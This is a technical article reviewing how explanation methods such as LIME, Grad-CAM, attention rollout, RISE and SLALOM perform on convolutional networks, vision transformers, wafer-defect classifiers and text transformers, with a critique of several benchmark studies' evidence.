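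A very narrow kernel can produce the opposite error. According to SLDS LMU's chapter, the fit can then be extremely good because the explained input is almost the only point that counts. The surrogate can match the model's output for that input without describing what happens when any feature changes.

A high R² also does not guarantee that an explanation will repeat, as the document results show. If the features and samples stay the same, a smaller leftover error makes the coefficients less noisy. But changing the regions also changes how many coefficients LIME estimates and how far apart they are, which can outweigh the better fit.

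Molnar advises trying several kernel widths and seeing whether the explanations make sense. Trying several widths is sensible, but a doctor could find smoothness a plausible reason for the mass's score. It would be more informative to lower the mass's smoothness, keep its radius and texture the same, and query the model again. The output would stay at 0.2, which would show that LIME's top-ranked measurement had no effect.

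## Thirteen explanation methods on convolutional networks and vision transformers

LIME runs on any image classifier, but most other explanation methods for images use the network's internal workings, so their performance can depend on how the network passes information along. In an August 2026 preprint, Nishankar and colleagues applied 13 methods to eight pretrained image networks. They used 1,000 ImageNet photographs and explained the class each network predicted. They scored the maps for faithfulness, localization (whether the map points to the object), robustness, complexity and computing time.

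### How the networks pass information along

A convolutional network such as ResNet-50 computes each value from a small neighbourhood in the layer below. In later layers, each value depends on a larger part of the image, but the values stay arranged in a grid. ResNet-50's last convolutional layer produces a 7 × 7 grid for each pattern it has learned. The network then averages each grid and computes the class scores as weighted sums of those averages.

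A standard vision transformer such as ViT-B/16 cuts the image into patches of 16 × 16 pixels and represents each patch by a list of numbers called a token. Each layer updates every token with a weighted mixture of all the tokens. An extra "class token", which belongs to no patch, is updated in the same way, and the classifier uses only that token. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (2020), the paper that introduced this design, reports that averaging the patch tokens works about as well, so transformers do not need a class token.

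A windowed transformer restricts attention to tokens in the same small window. The network in *Swin Transformer* (2021) shifts the windows between layers so information can cross the earlier borders. Swin has no class token and ends with a 7 × 7 grid, like ResNet-50.

A linear-attention network also lets every position draw on the whole image, but more cheaply. In ordinary attention, each position computes its own set of weights over all the others. *EfficientViT* (2022) replaces this with a simple product of a query $q_i$ from the receiving position and a key $k_j$ from each sending position, after setting negative values to zero (written $\phi$). With $v_j$ as the information that position $j$ sends, the output at position $i$ is

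$$o_i=\frac{\phi(q_i)\sum_j\phi(k_j)^{\top}v_j}{\phi(q_i)\sum_j\phi(k_j)^{\top}}$$

Neither sum depends on $i$, so the network computes both once and reuses them for every position, as *HSMLA* (2026) explains for a related design. This saves time but captures local detail poorly, so EfficientViT adds convolutions.

### Methods that are undefined on most transformers

Attention rollout estimates how much of each patch reaches the class token. Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, proposed it for text models. For each layer $l$, they average the attention weights into one matrix $W_l$. They then mix in the identity matrix $I$, because each token also carries its previous value forward, and multiply the layers together:

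$$A_l=\tfrac12W_l+\tfrac12I,\qquad R=A_LA_{L-1}\cdots A_1$$

Suppose the class token draws 30% from patch A's position in the last layer, and that position drew 30% from patch B in the layer before. This path carries 9% from B to the class token, and the matrix product adds up all such paths. The class token's row of $R$ is the explanation.

The method therefore needs a class token and an attention matrix covering the whole image. Only ViT-B/16 has both, so Nishankar and colleagues left the results for the other seven networks blank. They did the same for AttnLRP, which sends the class score backwards through the network and divides it among the inputs at each step. Its published rules cover ordinary attention but not the windowed, linear or other variants in the benchmark.

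Methods that fill these gaps may still be possible. For instance, in a transformer that averages its patches, rollout could average the patches' rows instead of using the class token's row, as long as the attention matrices can still be multiplied together.

Even where rollout runs, it ignores which class the user asks about, as Cheng et al. (2025) and *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026), a study of wafer defects, point out. For a photograph of a cat and a dog, it gives the same map for both classes. On ViT-B/16, its maps were the most stable of all 13 methods, but they were nearly flat, and the highest-scored pixel landed in a box around the object only slightly more often than a random pixel would.

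The flatness may come partly from multiplying so many matrices. *When Explanations Lie* (Sixt, Granz and Landgraf, 2020) proved that a long product of non-negative matrices generally converges to a matrix whose rows are all proportional to each other. The paper tested eight methods that send relevance backwards through convolutional networks, and seven gave maps that hardly depended on the later layers. Rollout's matrices are also non-negative, so the class token's map may end up much like any other token's.

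### Where Grad-CAM's assumption fails

Grad-CAM runs on all eight networks, but it assumes that the class score depends almost linearly on a grid of feature maps. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, define a weight for each feature map $A^k$ and class $c$, and then combine the maps:

$$\alpha_k^c=\frac1Z\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}},\qquad L^c_{ij}=\max\Bigl(0,\sum_k\alpha^c_kA^k_{ij}\Bigr)$$

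Here $y^c$ is the class score and $Z$ the number of positions in the grid. Averaging the gradient over positions loses nothing if it is the same everywhere. This is true of ResNet-50, whose class score, apart from a constant, is

$$y^c=\sum_kw^c_k\,\frac1Z\sum_{i,j}A^k_{ij}=\frac1Z\sum_{i,j}\Bigl(\sum_kw^c_kA^k_{ij}\Bigr)$$

The bracketed term on the right is the contribution of a single position. Suppose a network has two feature maps, for fur and water, with weights of 2 and −1 for the class "dog". If the fur values at four positions are 3, 1, 0 and 0, and the water values are 0, 0, 2 and 2, the positions contribute 6, 2, −2 and −2. Their average, 1, is the class score. Grad-CAM keeps the 6 and the 2, up to a constant factor, and sets the negative values to zero.

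A class token breaks this argument. After the last layer of ViT-B/16, only the class token affects the score, so the gradient for every patch token is zero and the map is blank. Nishankar and colleagues therefore applied Grad-CAM to the patch tokens as they enter the last block. From there, the patches reach the class token through attention:

$$z_{\text{cls}}=\sum_ia_iv_i$$

where $a_i$ is the attention weight of patch $i$ and $v_i$ is the information it sends. The gradient now differs between patches, because a patch with a weight of 0.9 has about nine times the influence of one with a weight of 0.1. Grad-CAM averages this difference away. If both patches look equally dog-like, it gives them about the same score, although nearly all the evidence came from one of them. Altering a patch also changes the attention weights themselves, which a linear formula cannot capture.

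Grad-CAM users must choose which layer and gradients to use. Wall, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Grad-CAM for Vision Transformers*, count well over 100 plausible versions of Grad-CAM for a single ViT-B/16. Of 175 papers that used such methods on vision transformers, only 26 justified their version or explicitly took it from earlier work on transformers. The choice can change the results a lot. In the benchmark, Grad-CAM's sensitivity to small image changes on ViT-B/16 was 1.94 with one implementation and 0.27 with another (lower is more stable).

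Grad-CAM++, a variant of Grad-CAM, had more serious trouble on ViT-B/16. It weights each position by a ratio of higher derivatives whose denominator can approach zero. In a rerun on 100 images, its median sensitivity was 2.0, but one image reached 523 and 12 others gave no usable map. On Swin it was as stable as Grad-CAM. Nishankar and colleagues attribute the difference between the models to global attention. A simpler reason could be that they took Swin's feature maps after its last attention layer, so neither method had to compute gradients through attention.

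Swin therefore satisfies the linear assumption, but a position in its last grid may not describe the pixels beneath it. Karjauv (2026), in *Rethinking Global Average Pooling*, applied each network's classifier separately to every position in the last grid. In Swin and MaxViT, another transformer, at least one position outside the object's box received the correct class in about 90% of images. For three convolutional networks, the figure was between 35% and 55%. Covering the object reduced the transformers' figures to 36% and 38%, so attention had probably carried evidence from the object into the background. A Grad-CAM map of Swin can highlight a patch of grass because that position holds information about the dog next to it.

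### The localization scores

The table shows how often the highest-scored pixel fell inside the object's box. Random pixels score about 0.61, because the boxes are large.

| Method | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 | Swin-B | EfficientViT-B2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency | 0.82 | 0.65 | 0.62 | 0.66 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.92 | 0.64 | 0.66 | 0.90 |
| Input × gradient | 0.86 | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.64 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.97 | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.92 |
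| VarGrad (variance of gradients under noise) | 0.98 | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.92 |
| GradientSHAP (SHAP approximated with gradients) | 0.92 | 0.70 | 0.73 | 0.84 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.98 | 0.93 | 1.00 | 0.55 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.97 | 0.49 | 1.00 | 0.56 |
| Occlusion | 0.95 | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.88 |
| RISE (averages many random masks) | 0.82 | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.78 |
| LIME | 0.94 | 0.87 | 0.86 | 0.90 |
| AttnLRP | – | 0.83 | – | – |
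| Attention rollout | – | 0.64 | – | – |

Grad-CAM scored higher than saliency on ResNet-50 (0.98 against 0.82) but lower on EfficientViT-B2 (0.55 against 0.66), where Grad-CAM's score was also below chance. Grad-CAM still scored 0.93 on ViT-B/16, although its assumption fails there too. A false assumption is therefore a good reason to test a method, but it does not show that the method's maps will miss the object.

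Nishankar and colleagues blame EfficientViT's linear attention, which lets every position draw on the whole image. In 20 images, the strength of EfficientViT's final features varied only about half as much across the grid as Swin's did. That makes their explanation plausible, but the usual EfficientViT classifier also appears to have nonlinear layers between the last feature map and the class scores. These layers would break Grad-CAM's assumption whatever kind of attention the model used. Training an EfficientViT with a plain linear classifier would help separate the two causes.

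### Gradient methods on windowed attention

Gradient methods need only a differentiable network, and Swin is differentiable. Yet the six gradient methods in the table localized objects much less well on Swin, where their average score was 0.70, than on ResNet-50, where it was 0.91.

Nishankar and colleagues attribute this decline to Swin's windows, which restrict gradient flow between distant tokens. Their results give little support for that, because the average on ViT-B/16, which has no windows, was 0.71. The cause is more likely something that both transformers share.

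VarGrad's average sensitivity was 73.5 on Swin, compared with 0.6 on ResNet-50, although a few extreme images account for most of the Swin average. The preprint's hypothesis is that noise pushes tokens near a window's edge across the boundary. As stated, this seems wrong, because a token's window depends on its position in the image, which pixel noise does not change.

### LIME's scores

LIME was the most consistent localizer in the benchmark. Its lowest localization score on the eight networks was 0.80, higher than that of any other method that ran on all eight. It did much worse on the other measures.

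| Measure for LIME | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 | Swin-B | EfficientViT-B2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity to small image changes (lower is better) | 1.31 | 1.68 | 1.90 | 1.63 |
| Faithfulness correlation (higher is better) | 0.013 | −0.014 | −0.001 | −0.038 |
| Faithfulness estimate (higher is better) | 0.015 | −0.051 | −0.248 | 0.038 |
| Concentration of the map | 0.76 | 0.87 | 0.86 | 0.81 |

On ResNet-50, LIME was the least stable of the 11 methods that ran. Nishankar and colleagues fixed the seed for SmoothGrad, VarGrad and RISE, but do not mention LIME's seed or how many samples LIME used. If LIME drew new samples for each slightly altered image, its sensitivity score mixes poor robustness with poor reproducibility.

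The benchmark converted all scores to absolute values before estimating faithfulness, so a region that LIME had marked as strong evidence against the class counted as evidence for it. This could account for some of LIME's poor result on Swin, where the negative faithfulness estimate would otherwise mean that pixels with higher LIME scores tended to have less effect on the output.

LIME's concentration is high partly because it scores whole regions instead of single pixels, according to the preprint. A LIME explanation took about 1.5 seconds, compared with 0.03 for Grad-CAM and 11 for occlusion.

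### Which conclusions survive the preprint's own warnings

Nishankar and colleagues warn that the box scores saturate because many objects are large and central, so any compact map centred on the image will usually succeed. For six methods, not including LIME, they therefore also measured the share of each map's total attribution that fell within the object's exact outline. A random map would score 0.18 on this measure.

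| Method | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 | Swin-B | EfficientViT-B2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency | 0.44 | 0.30 | 0.29 | 0.38 |
| Input × gradient | 0.44 | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.39 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.46 | 0.40 | 0.37 | 0.45 |
| VarGrad | 0.58 | 0.40 | 0.39 | 0.57 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.58 | 0.56 | 0.51 | 0.27 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.51 | 0.44 | 0.50 | 0.30 |

Grad-CAM's perfect score on Swin drops to 0.51, so about half of its attribution fell outside the object. VarGrad equalled or beat Grad-CAM on five of the eight networks. But Grad-CAM kept a clear lead on the other three, ViT-B/16, Swin and MaxViT, so the boxes do not fully explain its advantage.

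Under the stricter measure, Grad-CAM still fails on EfficientViT, and the reversal between Grad-CAM and saliency remains. The gradient methods still do worse on the two softmax transformers than on ResNet-50, again with little difference between ViT-B/16 and Swin.

The broader claim that rankings do not transfer from convolutional networks to transformers needs qualifying. When the six methods are ranked by these outline scores, the ResNet-50 ranking has a correlation of 0.82 with the ranking for ViT-B/16 and 0.88 with that for Swin, but −0.09 with that for EfficientViT-B2. Six methods are too few for precise estimates, but the ResNet-50 ranking seems to have predicted the rankings for the first two transformers reasonably well and the third not at all. The networks also range from about 9 million to 88 million parameters, so size may explain some of the differences.

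The faithfulness correlation scores also call for caution, because they hardly differed between methods. For each image, the test altered 224 pixels in each of 20 trials and correlated the altered pixels' scores with the change in the model's output. Since 224 pixels are under 0.5% of the image, the output probably barely changed. Correlations between two unrelated quantities over 20 trials typically vary by about 0.23, and the preprint reports a spread of 0.22 to 0.25 between images, so the scores look like pure chance.

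Some of the results may also rest on fewer than 1,000 images. Chance correlations averaged over 1,000 images should mostly stay within 0.015 of zero, but the reported averages range from −0.072 to 0.085. For three of the eight networks, every box score is a multiple of 0.02, as it would be with 50 images. With 50 images, a score of 0.80 has a standard error of about 0.06, so small differences in the box scores could easily be due to chance. Grad-CAM's fall from 0.98 to 0.55 is too large to be due to chance.

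The benchmark's firmest results concern localization, because faithfulness correlation was uninformative and the faithfulness estimate was inconclusive after correction for multiple tests. A map that highlights the object is faithful only if the network relied on the object. When Karjauv covered the objects, the five networks he tested still assigned the correct class to some background position in 25% to 38% of images. For a network that uses the background, a faithful map should sometimes highlight areas outside the box, which the benchmark would count as a miss.

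## Explaining defect classifiers for semiconductor wafers

A chip factory tests every chip on a silicon wafer and records the results as a wafer map, a small picture of where chips passed or failed. The failures often form a pattern, such as a ring near the edge or a cluster in the centre. In *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (May 2026), Jia, Zhao and Li used classifiers of these patterns to test the general idea that an explanation method is more faithful the more directly it reads the operations that the model uses to decide. They call this the native-readout hypothesis.

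On this view, attention rollout should suit a vision transformer, because it combines the attention weights that carry information to the class token. Grad-CAM should suit it less well, because it estimates importance from gradients, which a network does not compute when it makes a prediction.

The researchers used 172,950 labelled maps from WM-811K, a public dataset. Each map is labelled with one of eight failure patterns or with "none", which accounts for about 85% of the maps. They shrank each map to 64 × 64 pixels and trained four backbones from scratch, each with three seeds. One run of the Swin transformer failed to learn, so they replaced its seed.

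They then ran the deletion test on 198 maps per seed, with equal numbers from each class. In 20 steps, they set the highest-scored pixels to zero, the value for the background outside the wafer. The test score is the average probability of the predicted class over these steps, so lower is better.

| Backbone | Method | Balanced accuracy | Deletion score | Score for random order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
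| ViT-Tiny | Attention rollout | 0.799 | 0.211 | 0.480 |
| Swin-Tiny | Grad-CAM | 0.822 | 0.432 | 0.475 |
| ResNet-18 with attention modules | Grad-CAM | 0.901 | 0.495 | 0.498 |
| DenseNet-121 | Grad-CAM | 0.901 | 0.525 | 0.508 |

Balanced accuracy is the share of maps classified correctly in each class, averaged over the classes. The last column comes from one training seed per backbone, and the other columns are averages over three seeds.

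Rollout on the vision transformer had the best score with every seed and in eight of the nine classes. It also scored best on the 140 maps that all four models classified correctly, with 0.216 against 0.45 to 0.55 for the three Grad-CAM pairings. This second comparison matters because the transformer was the least accurate model, and a weak classifier might rely on only a few pixels, which would make its explanations look good in this test.

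### Grad-CAM at chance level

Deleting pixels in random order gives a score of about 0.5. Grad-CAM therefore did no better than chance on the two convolutional networks and only slightly better on Swin. On ResNet-18, its maps showed nearly the same blob in the upper left corner for all nine classes. So the experiment compares one informative method with three sets of maps that contain almost no information about the prediction.

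Low resolution is probably part of the reason. For a 64 × 64 image, the last feature map is only a 2 × 2 grid in Swin and in the standard ResNet-18 and DenseNet-121. Grad-CAM therefore computes only four values for the whole wafer and cannot single out a small cluster of failures, while Rollout scores 256 separate patches. Applying Grad-CAM to an earlier layer with a finer grid would show how much of the gap comes from resolution and how much from Grad-CAM's use of gradients.

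Jia and colleagues included Swin to separate the type of network from the form of its output. Swin uses attention, like the vision transformer, but keeps a spatial feature map to the end, like a convolutional network. Swin should therefore behave like the vision transformer if the type of network determines which explanation method fits, but work with Grad-CAM, as the convolutional networks do, if the form of the output determines it.

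Jia and colleagues conclude that the form of the output matters, since Swin's score is much closer to those of the convolutional networks. The comparison is a good idea, but the result only weakly supports their conclusion. Rollout cannot run on Swin, which has no class token, so there is no attention-based score to compare with Grad-CAM's. With the same seed, Grad-CAM scored 0.440 on Swin and random deletion scored 0.475, which shows that Grad-CAM can run on Swin but is little evidence that the method suits the model.

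### Random masks as a control

The gap between rollout and Grad-CAM could also come from the models. Perhaps the vision transformer relies on a few pixels that any method would find, while the other networks use evidence from across the whole wafer. To check, the researchers explained all four models with *RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018), which was designed to work on any image classifier.

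RISE draws a coarse grid of random ones and zeros, enlarges it smoothly to the size of the image and multiplies the two, which darkens parts of the image. It then records the class probability and repeats this thousands of times. The score of pixel $\lambda$ is roughly the average probability over the masks that left it visible:

$$S(\lambda)\approx\frac{1}{N\,\mathbb{E}[M]}\sum_{i=1}^{N}f(I\odot M_i)\,M_i(\lambda)$$

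Here $I$ is the image, $M_i$ is one of $N$ masks, $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel, and $\mathbb{E}[M]$ is the average mask value. Suppose the masks show or hide each half of an image, and the model outputs 0.9 with both halves visible, 0.8 with only the left, 0.1 with only the right and 0 with neither. If the four masks are equally common, the left half scores (0.9 + 0.8)/2 = 0.85 and the right half scores (0.9 + 0.1)/2 = 0.5. The right half's score greatly overstates its effect because half the masks that show it also show the left. Only the ranking of the scores is meaningful, and the deletion test uses only that ranking.

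With 4,000 masks per wafer map, RISE brought the deletion scores of all four models to between 0.091 and 0.130. This is the study's best evidence that the gap came from the explanation methods. In every model, removing the right pixels quickly changed the prediction, but Grad-CAM had not identified them.

The same result is a problem for the hypothesis, because RISE does not use the model's internals, yet it beat every architecture-specific method, including rollout, which scored 0.221 on the same transformer. Jia and colleagues respond that the hypothesis only predicts how the architecture-specific methods compare with one another. That is a much weaker claim, and less useful to someone who can run 4,000 queries per image. Rollout needs only one pass through the network, so it is still useful where speed matters.

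RISE also has an advantage in this test because it builds its map by darkening pixels towards zero, and the test scores that map by setting pixels to zero. For the same model, the best ranking of inputs can depend on how the test changes them. For example, suppose a model outputs $3a+b$, with $a=1$ and $b=5$. Setting $a$ to zero lowers the output by 3, and setting $b$ to zero lowers it by 5, so the best explanation ranks $b$ first. If the test instead lowers each input by one unit, the output falls by 3 for $a$ and by 1 for $b$, so the best explanation ranks $a$ first.

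*Back to the Baseline* (Picard, Boissin and colleagues, 2025) found that, for linear models, RISE, occlusion, integrated gradients and input × gradient get the best possible deletion score when the test replaces inputs with zeros. Saliency and SmoothGrad get the best possible score when the test adds random noise instead. The paper also tested over 15 methods on a ResNet-50 with more than 2,000 ImageNet photographs. Their ranking changed with how the test altered the inputs, and the same happened with a vision transformer.

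### Blurring instead of zeroing

Jia and colleagues repeated the deletion test with blurred pixels in place of zeros. These scores all come from one training seed per backbone.

| Backbone and method | Filled with zeros | Blurred |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-Tiny, rollout | 0.221 | 0.693 |
| Swin-Tiny, Grad-CAM | 0.440 | 0.700 |
| ResNet-18, Grad-CAM | 0.486 | 0.559 |
| DenseNet-121, Grad-CAM | 0.544 | 0.681 |

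The two convolutional networks moved ahead of the two transformers, but the order within each pair stayed the same, so the order was only partly reversed, although the paper calls it a reversal. With 198 maps, differences of about 0.02 could easily be due to chance, so only ResNet-18 clearly differs from the others.

One reading is that the methods do differ in suitability and that blurring is a bad way to delete a defect. A blurred cluster of failed chips leaves a smudge in the same place, which the model may still recognize. This would hurt rollout most, because its top-scored pixels form small, scattered spots that the blur fills in from the surrounding evidence. A good classifier can often fill in a small blurred region from its surroundings, which is why Petsiuk and colleagues rejected blurring for deletion in 2018.

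Alternatively, filling with zeros may favour certain pairs of model and method. Zeros leave holes in the wafer that real wafer maps do not have, and a model's output may change because of the holes as well as the missing failures. The effect may be especially strong for a transformer that cuts the image into patches when a map like rollout's removes whole patches at once.

Experiments on photographs show that such reactions can be large. Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022), in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, blacked out patches of ImageNet images and found that a ResNet-50's predictions shifted towards classes such as "crossword puzzle" and "maze", whichever patches they removed. When they removed the regions that LIME scored highest, the model's predictions changed about as fast as when they removed random regions, so the test could not distinguish LIME's explanations from random ones.

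A vision transformer can avoid this problem because it can process an image with some patches missing. When Jain and colleagues dropped patches from the transformer's input instead of blacking them out, LIME's explanations were clearly better than random ones. *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (2025) gives further examples of partly hidden images that transformers classify correctly when the hidden patches are dropped, but that a ResNet-50 gets wrong. The wafer study instead filled the hidden regions with zeros for all four models.

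The wafer test, by contrast, could distinguish useful explanations from random ones, since RISE scored far better than random deletion on both convolutional networks. Grad-CAM's poor scores on those networks therefore show that it failed to find the pixels that matter when deleted pixels are set to zero. Rollout also beat random deletion by a wide margin on its own model. It remains unclear whether the pixels that RISE and Rollout found were evidence of the defect or just the places where zeroing pixels disturbed the model most.

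The blurred results cannot answer this question because the study gives no random-order scores for blurring. Rollout's score of 0.693 would be good if random deletion scored 0.85 on the same transformer, but poor if it scored 0.65. The difference between 0.693 and ResNet-18's 0.559 reflects both the quality of the two explanations and the effect of blur on two different networks. Changing failed chips to passed ones would also help, because it would remove the defect and leave a wafer that could really exist.

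No single way of filling in a deleted image region suits every model. Picard and colleagues compared common fills and found that the ones removing more information also produced less natural images. Repainting the region with a generative model can fail too. If a classifier recognizes a husky by the snow behind it, the generator may fill the deleted background with snow again.

Researchers have not settled on which fill to use. Møller, Ibragimov and Igel (2026), in *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness*, follow the usual convention of zeros for the deletion test and a blurred starting image for the insertion test. They also train a network to produce explanations that score well on this kind of test, which risks building any quirk of the fill into the explanations. *Learn to Rank* (2026) averages its scores over black, mean-coloured and blurred fills. Averaging makes the result depend less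 on any one fill, but it can hide disagreement between them. On the wafers, averaging the two fills would put rollout first again, at 0.457, and would not show that it ranked below both convolutional pairings under blurring.

### What the ablations add

Two further experiments kept the vision transformer but changed the explanation method. Grad-CAM scored 0.492, about the same as random deletion. The last layer's attention weights alone scored 0.367, between Grad-CAM and full rollout. Jia and colleagues conclude that about 42% of rollout's advantage over Grad-CAM on the convolutional networks comes from using attention directly, and about 52% from combining all twelve layers.

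The 42% is doubtful because the researchers applied Grad-CAM to the transformer's last layer, where it returns a blank map, as it does on ViT-B/16. The paper's example map is blank. Deleting pixels in the order of a blank map is effectively arbitrary, so we should expect a score near the random one, even if Grad-CAM might do well on a better layer.

The result for the last layer's attention is more informative, but it does not obviously support the hypothesis. The model uses these weights in its final update of the class token, although the researchers averaged them over the layer's three attention heads, which are parallel sets of weights. Rollout takes the same averages and multiplies them together across layers, which the model never does. Last-layer attention is therefore closer to the model's actual operations, but it scored worse than rollout. Tracing information back through all the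 layers seems to have mattered more than reading any one layer directly.

### Photographs of manufactured objects

The second dataset, MVTec AD, contains 5,354 photographs of objects and materials in 15 categories, some with defects. Jia and colleagues fine-tuned ImageNet-pretrained versions of the four backbones, this time only to distinguish good items from defective ones. They used one training seed and explained 200 photographs of defective items, again filling with zeros. The last column shows how well each architecture-specific map overlapped with the marked defect, with 1 a perfect match.

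| Backbone and its method | Deletion score | Deletion score with RISE | Overlap with defect |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, Grad-CAM | 0.413 | 0.886 | 0.133 |
| Swin-Tiny, Grad-CAM | 0.509 | 0.709 | 0.102 |
| DenseNet-121, Grad-CAM | 0.671 | 0.938 | 0.141 |
| ViT-Tiny, rollout | 0.770 | 0.656 | 0.244 |

Almost all the results changed. Rollout went from the best architecture-specific score to the worst, and RISE no longer gave the models similar scores. Grad-CAM scored higher than RISE on the three networks with spatial feature maps, including Swin, while rollout scored lower than RISE on the vision transformer. Jia and colleagues take this as support for their view that Swin belongs with the convolutional networks. They suggest that pretraining gave the backbones different internal features, and note that the vision transformer was again the least accurate.

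A simpler explanation is that blanking out part of an object makes it look defective. In the deletion test, the probability of "defective" should fall as the defect disappears, but each blank patch may look like a new defect to the model. DenseNet-121 gave "defective" an average probability of 0.938 as the photograph was gradually blanked out in the order of RISE's ranking. This effect would harm RISE's map as well as its deletion score, because if every masked photograph looks defective, all the masks get nearly the same weight and the map is mostly noise. Finer masks did not help, which fits this explanation.

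If it is correct, the second dataset gives little evidence about which method suits which model, and rollout's last place there is no more reliable than its first place on the wafers. Blanking out patches in photographs of good items and counting how often the models start calling them defective would settle the question, but the study does not include this check.

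## Why linear explanations fit text transformers badly

A linear surrogate for a text classifier gives each word a score and adds the scores. A transformer's attention layers take weighted averages instead. Deleting a word changes a sum and an average in different ways, so a linear surrogate can fit a transformer badly no matter how many samples LIME draws.

### Adding and averaging

Suppose a sentiment classifier outputs log odds, the logarithm of the ratio between the probability that a review is positive and the probability that it is negative. A score of 0 means a 50% probability that the review is positive, 2 means 88% and −1 means 27%. Word A alone scores 2 and word B alone scores −1. The model's attention weights both words equally, so the text "A B" scores their average, 0.5.

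An additive model has one weight per word and an offset $b$, which is its score for an empty text. To match the two single-word texts, its weights must be $2-b$ and $-1-b$, so its prediction for "A B" is

$$b+(2-b)+(-1-b)=1-b$$

If the empty text scores 0, the additive model predicts 1, twice the true score. It is right only if the empty text scores 0.5. Adding a third word, C, that scores 1 alone rules out even that case, because "A C" averages 1.5 and requires the empty text to score 1.5, while "A B" still requires 0.5.

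The error grows with the share of the text that is deleted. In a 100-word text where every word gets equal attention, a linear model that is accurate for tiny changes understates the effect of deleting five words by 5% and of deleting half the words by 50%. LIME deletes anywhere from one word to all of them, so a sum and an average differ a lot for many of its samples, although the kernel gives little weight to the most heavily cut texts.

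### The theorem and its assumptions

Leemann, Fastowski and colleagues (2024) prove a general version of this mismatch in *Attention Mechanisms Don't Learn Additive Models*. They consider any additive model that gives at least one word a non-zero weight after the first position, including models whose weights depend on position. No choice of parameters makes the transformer they analyze equal such a model on every text up to the transformer's maximum length.

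The proof uses texts that repeat one word. In "perfect perfect perfect", each copy contributes the same vector $v$ and gets a third of the attention, so the result is $v/3+v/3+v/3=v$. Thirty copies also give $v$. The residual connection then adds the token's previous vector, which is also the same for every length. The rest of the layer therefore receives the same input and returns the same output however long the text is, whereas adding a copy with a non-zero weight changes the additive model's score.

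Adding more layers does not help. The copies are still identical to one another when they leave the first layer, so the second layer has the same problem, as does every layer after it. Using several attention heads in parallel fails for the same reason.

The proof omits positional embeddings, which real transformers use to mark each word's position. With them, the copies of "perfect" differ. Leemann and colleagues reply that the network would have to undo the averaging for every possible text, and that there are far too many texts for a layer of realistic size to do this. I find this less convincing than the theorem, because a network that could estimate a text's length would only need to multiply the average by that length.

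The proof also treats the class token as an ordinary word. BERT, a widely used text transformer, puts this token before every text and bases its classification on it, so its input never consists of one repeated word. Suppose the class token carries no sentiment and gets as much attention as 1,000 ordinary words. One copy of "perfect" then gets about 0.10% of the attention and ten copies get 0.99%, almost ten times as much. Later layers could scale these small amounts up into something very close to a sum. The theorem therefore does not rule out a nearly additive BERT, and finding out whether training produces one requires experiments.

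### What trained transformers do

Leemann and colleagues trained transformers and simple fully connected networks on artificial reviews whose labels followed an additive rule. The vocabulary had ten words, with weights from −1.5 for "worst" to 1.5 for "perfect", and the average review had 15 words. They then tested the models on "perfect" repeated an increasing number of times, where each copy adds 1.5 to the true log odds. The fully connected networks followed this rise fairly well. BERT, its smaller version DistilBERT, and GPT-2, which reads from left to right, gave almost constant outputs however many layers they had.

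These were standard models with positional embeddings, so the main omission in the proof made little difference here. But "perfect" made up only 5% of the training words, so long runs of it were unlike anything in their training data.

Very short texts show the averaging more directly. A four-layer BERT scored both "perfect" and "perfect perfect" at 2.5. It scored "worst" at −2.6 and "worst worst" at −2.5. To match the "perfect" scores, an additive model must let "perfect" add nothing in second place, so it predicts −2.6 for "worst perfect". BERT scored it 0.0, close to the average of the two words' scores.

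Kernel SHAP scored the repeated word above the true 1.5 in short texts and below it in long ones, as we would expect if the model's output were constant. If the output stays 6 above its value for the empty text, SHAP gives 6 to a single copy, 1.5 to each of four copies and 0.6 to each of ten. These scores describe the model correctly, but they do not show the rule behind the data, because the model never learned it. This matters most to scientists who explain a model in order to learn about the world.

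### Two scores for each word

As an alternative surrogate, Leemann and colleagues propose SLALOM (Softmax-Linked Additive Log Odds Model), which imitates the averaging. Each word $t_i$ gets a value $v$, its score when it stands alone, and an importance $s$, which sets its share of the average:

$$F(t)=\sum_i\alpha_i\,v(t_i),\qquad \alpha_i=\frac{e^{s(t_i)}}{\sum_j e^{s(t_j)}}$$

If A and B from the example have equal importance, their values average to 0.5, as they should. If A's importance is 1.1 higher than B's, A gets three quarters of the weight and the text scores 1.25. In a real film review, the word "the" had a positive value but very low importance, so almost any other word could outweigh it.

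SLALOM fitted the transformers trained on artificial reviews better than a linear surrogate did. It reduced the typical error in log odds from 0.51 to 0.27 for a one-layer BERT, but only from 0.45 to 0.41 for a one-layer GPT-2.

Leemann and colleagues also deleted up to ten tokens (words or parts of words) from real texts and used each explanation to predict the change in output. The squared error of SLALOM's high-fidelity version was up to 70% lower than that of the runner-up, AttnLRP. Part of this gain may come from fitting this version to texts with at most five deletions, which are much like the test texts, whereas LIME by default deletes far more tokens. An average changes almost linearly when so few tokens are deleted, so a linear model fitted to the same texts might have done much better than LIME.

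Using two scores also reveals an ambiguity that a single score hides. Suppose the output is 2 for A alone, 1 for C alone and 0 for the empty text, and attention is equal. Deleting C from "A C" raises the output from 1.5 to 2, so C lowers the output in this text, although it is positive on its own. C's Shapley value, which averages over both orders of adding the words, is +0.25. A reader could easily think this means that deleting C would lower the output.

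Leemann and colleagues' own method for merging the two scores has the same problem. Their derivation gives an effect proportional to $e^{s}(v-F)$, where $F$ is the score of the whole text. But they rank words by $v\,e^{s}$, which omits $F$ and makes C look helpful again.

### When an inexact summary is enough

Many users only want to know which words matter and in which direction, and a linear fit can often tell them. In the earlier example with A and B, if the empty text scores 0, a linear fit that counts the four possible texts equally gives A a coefficient of 1.75 and B −1.25. It misses each text's score by only 0.125, and both signs and the ranking of the two words are right.

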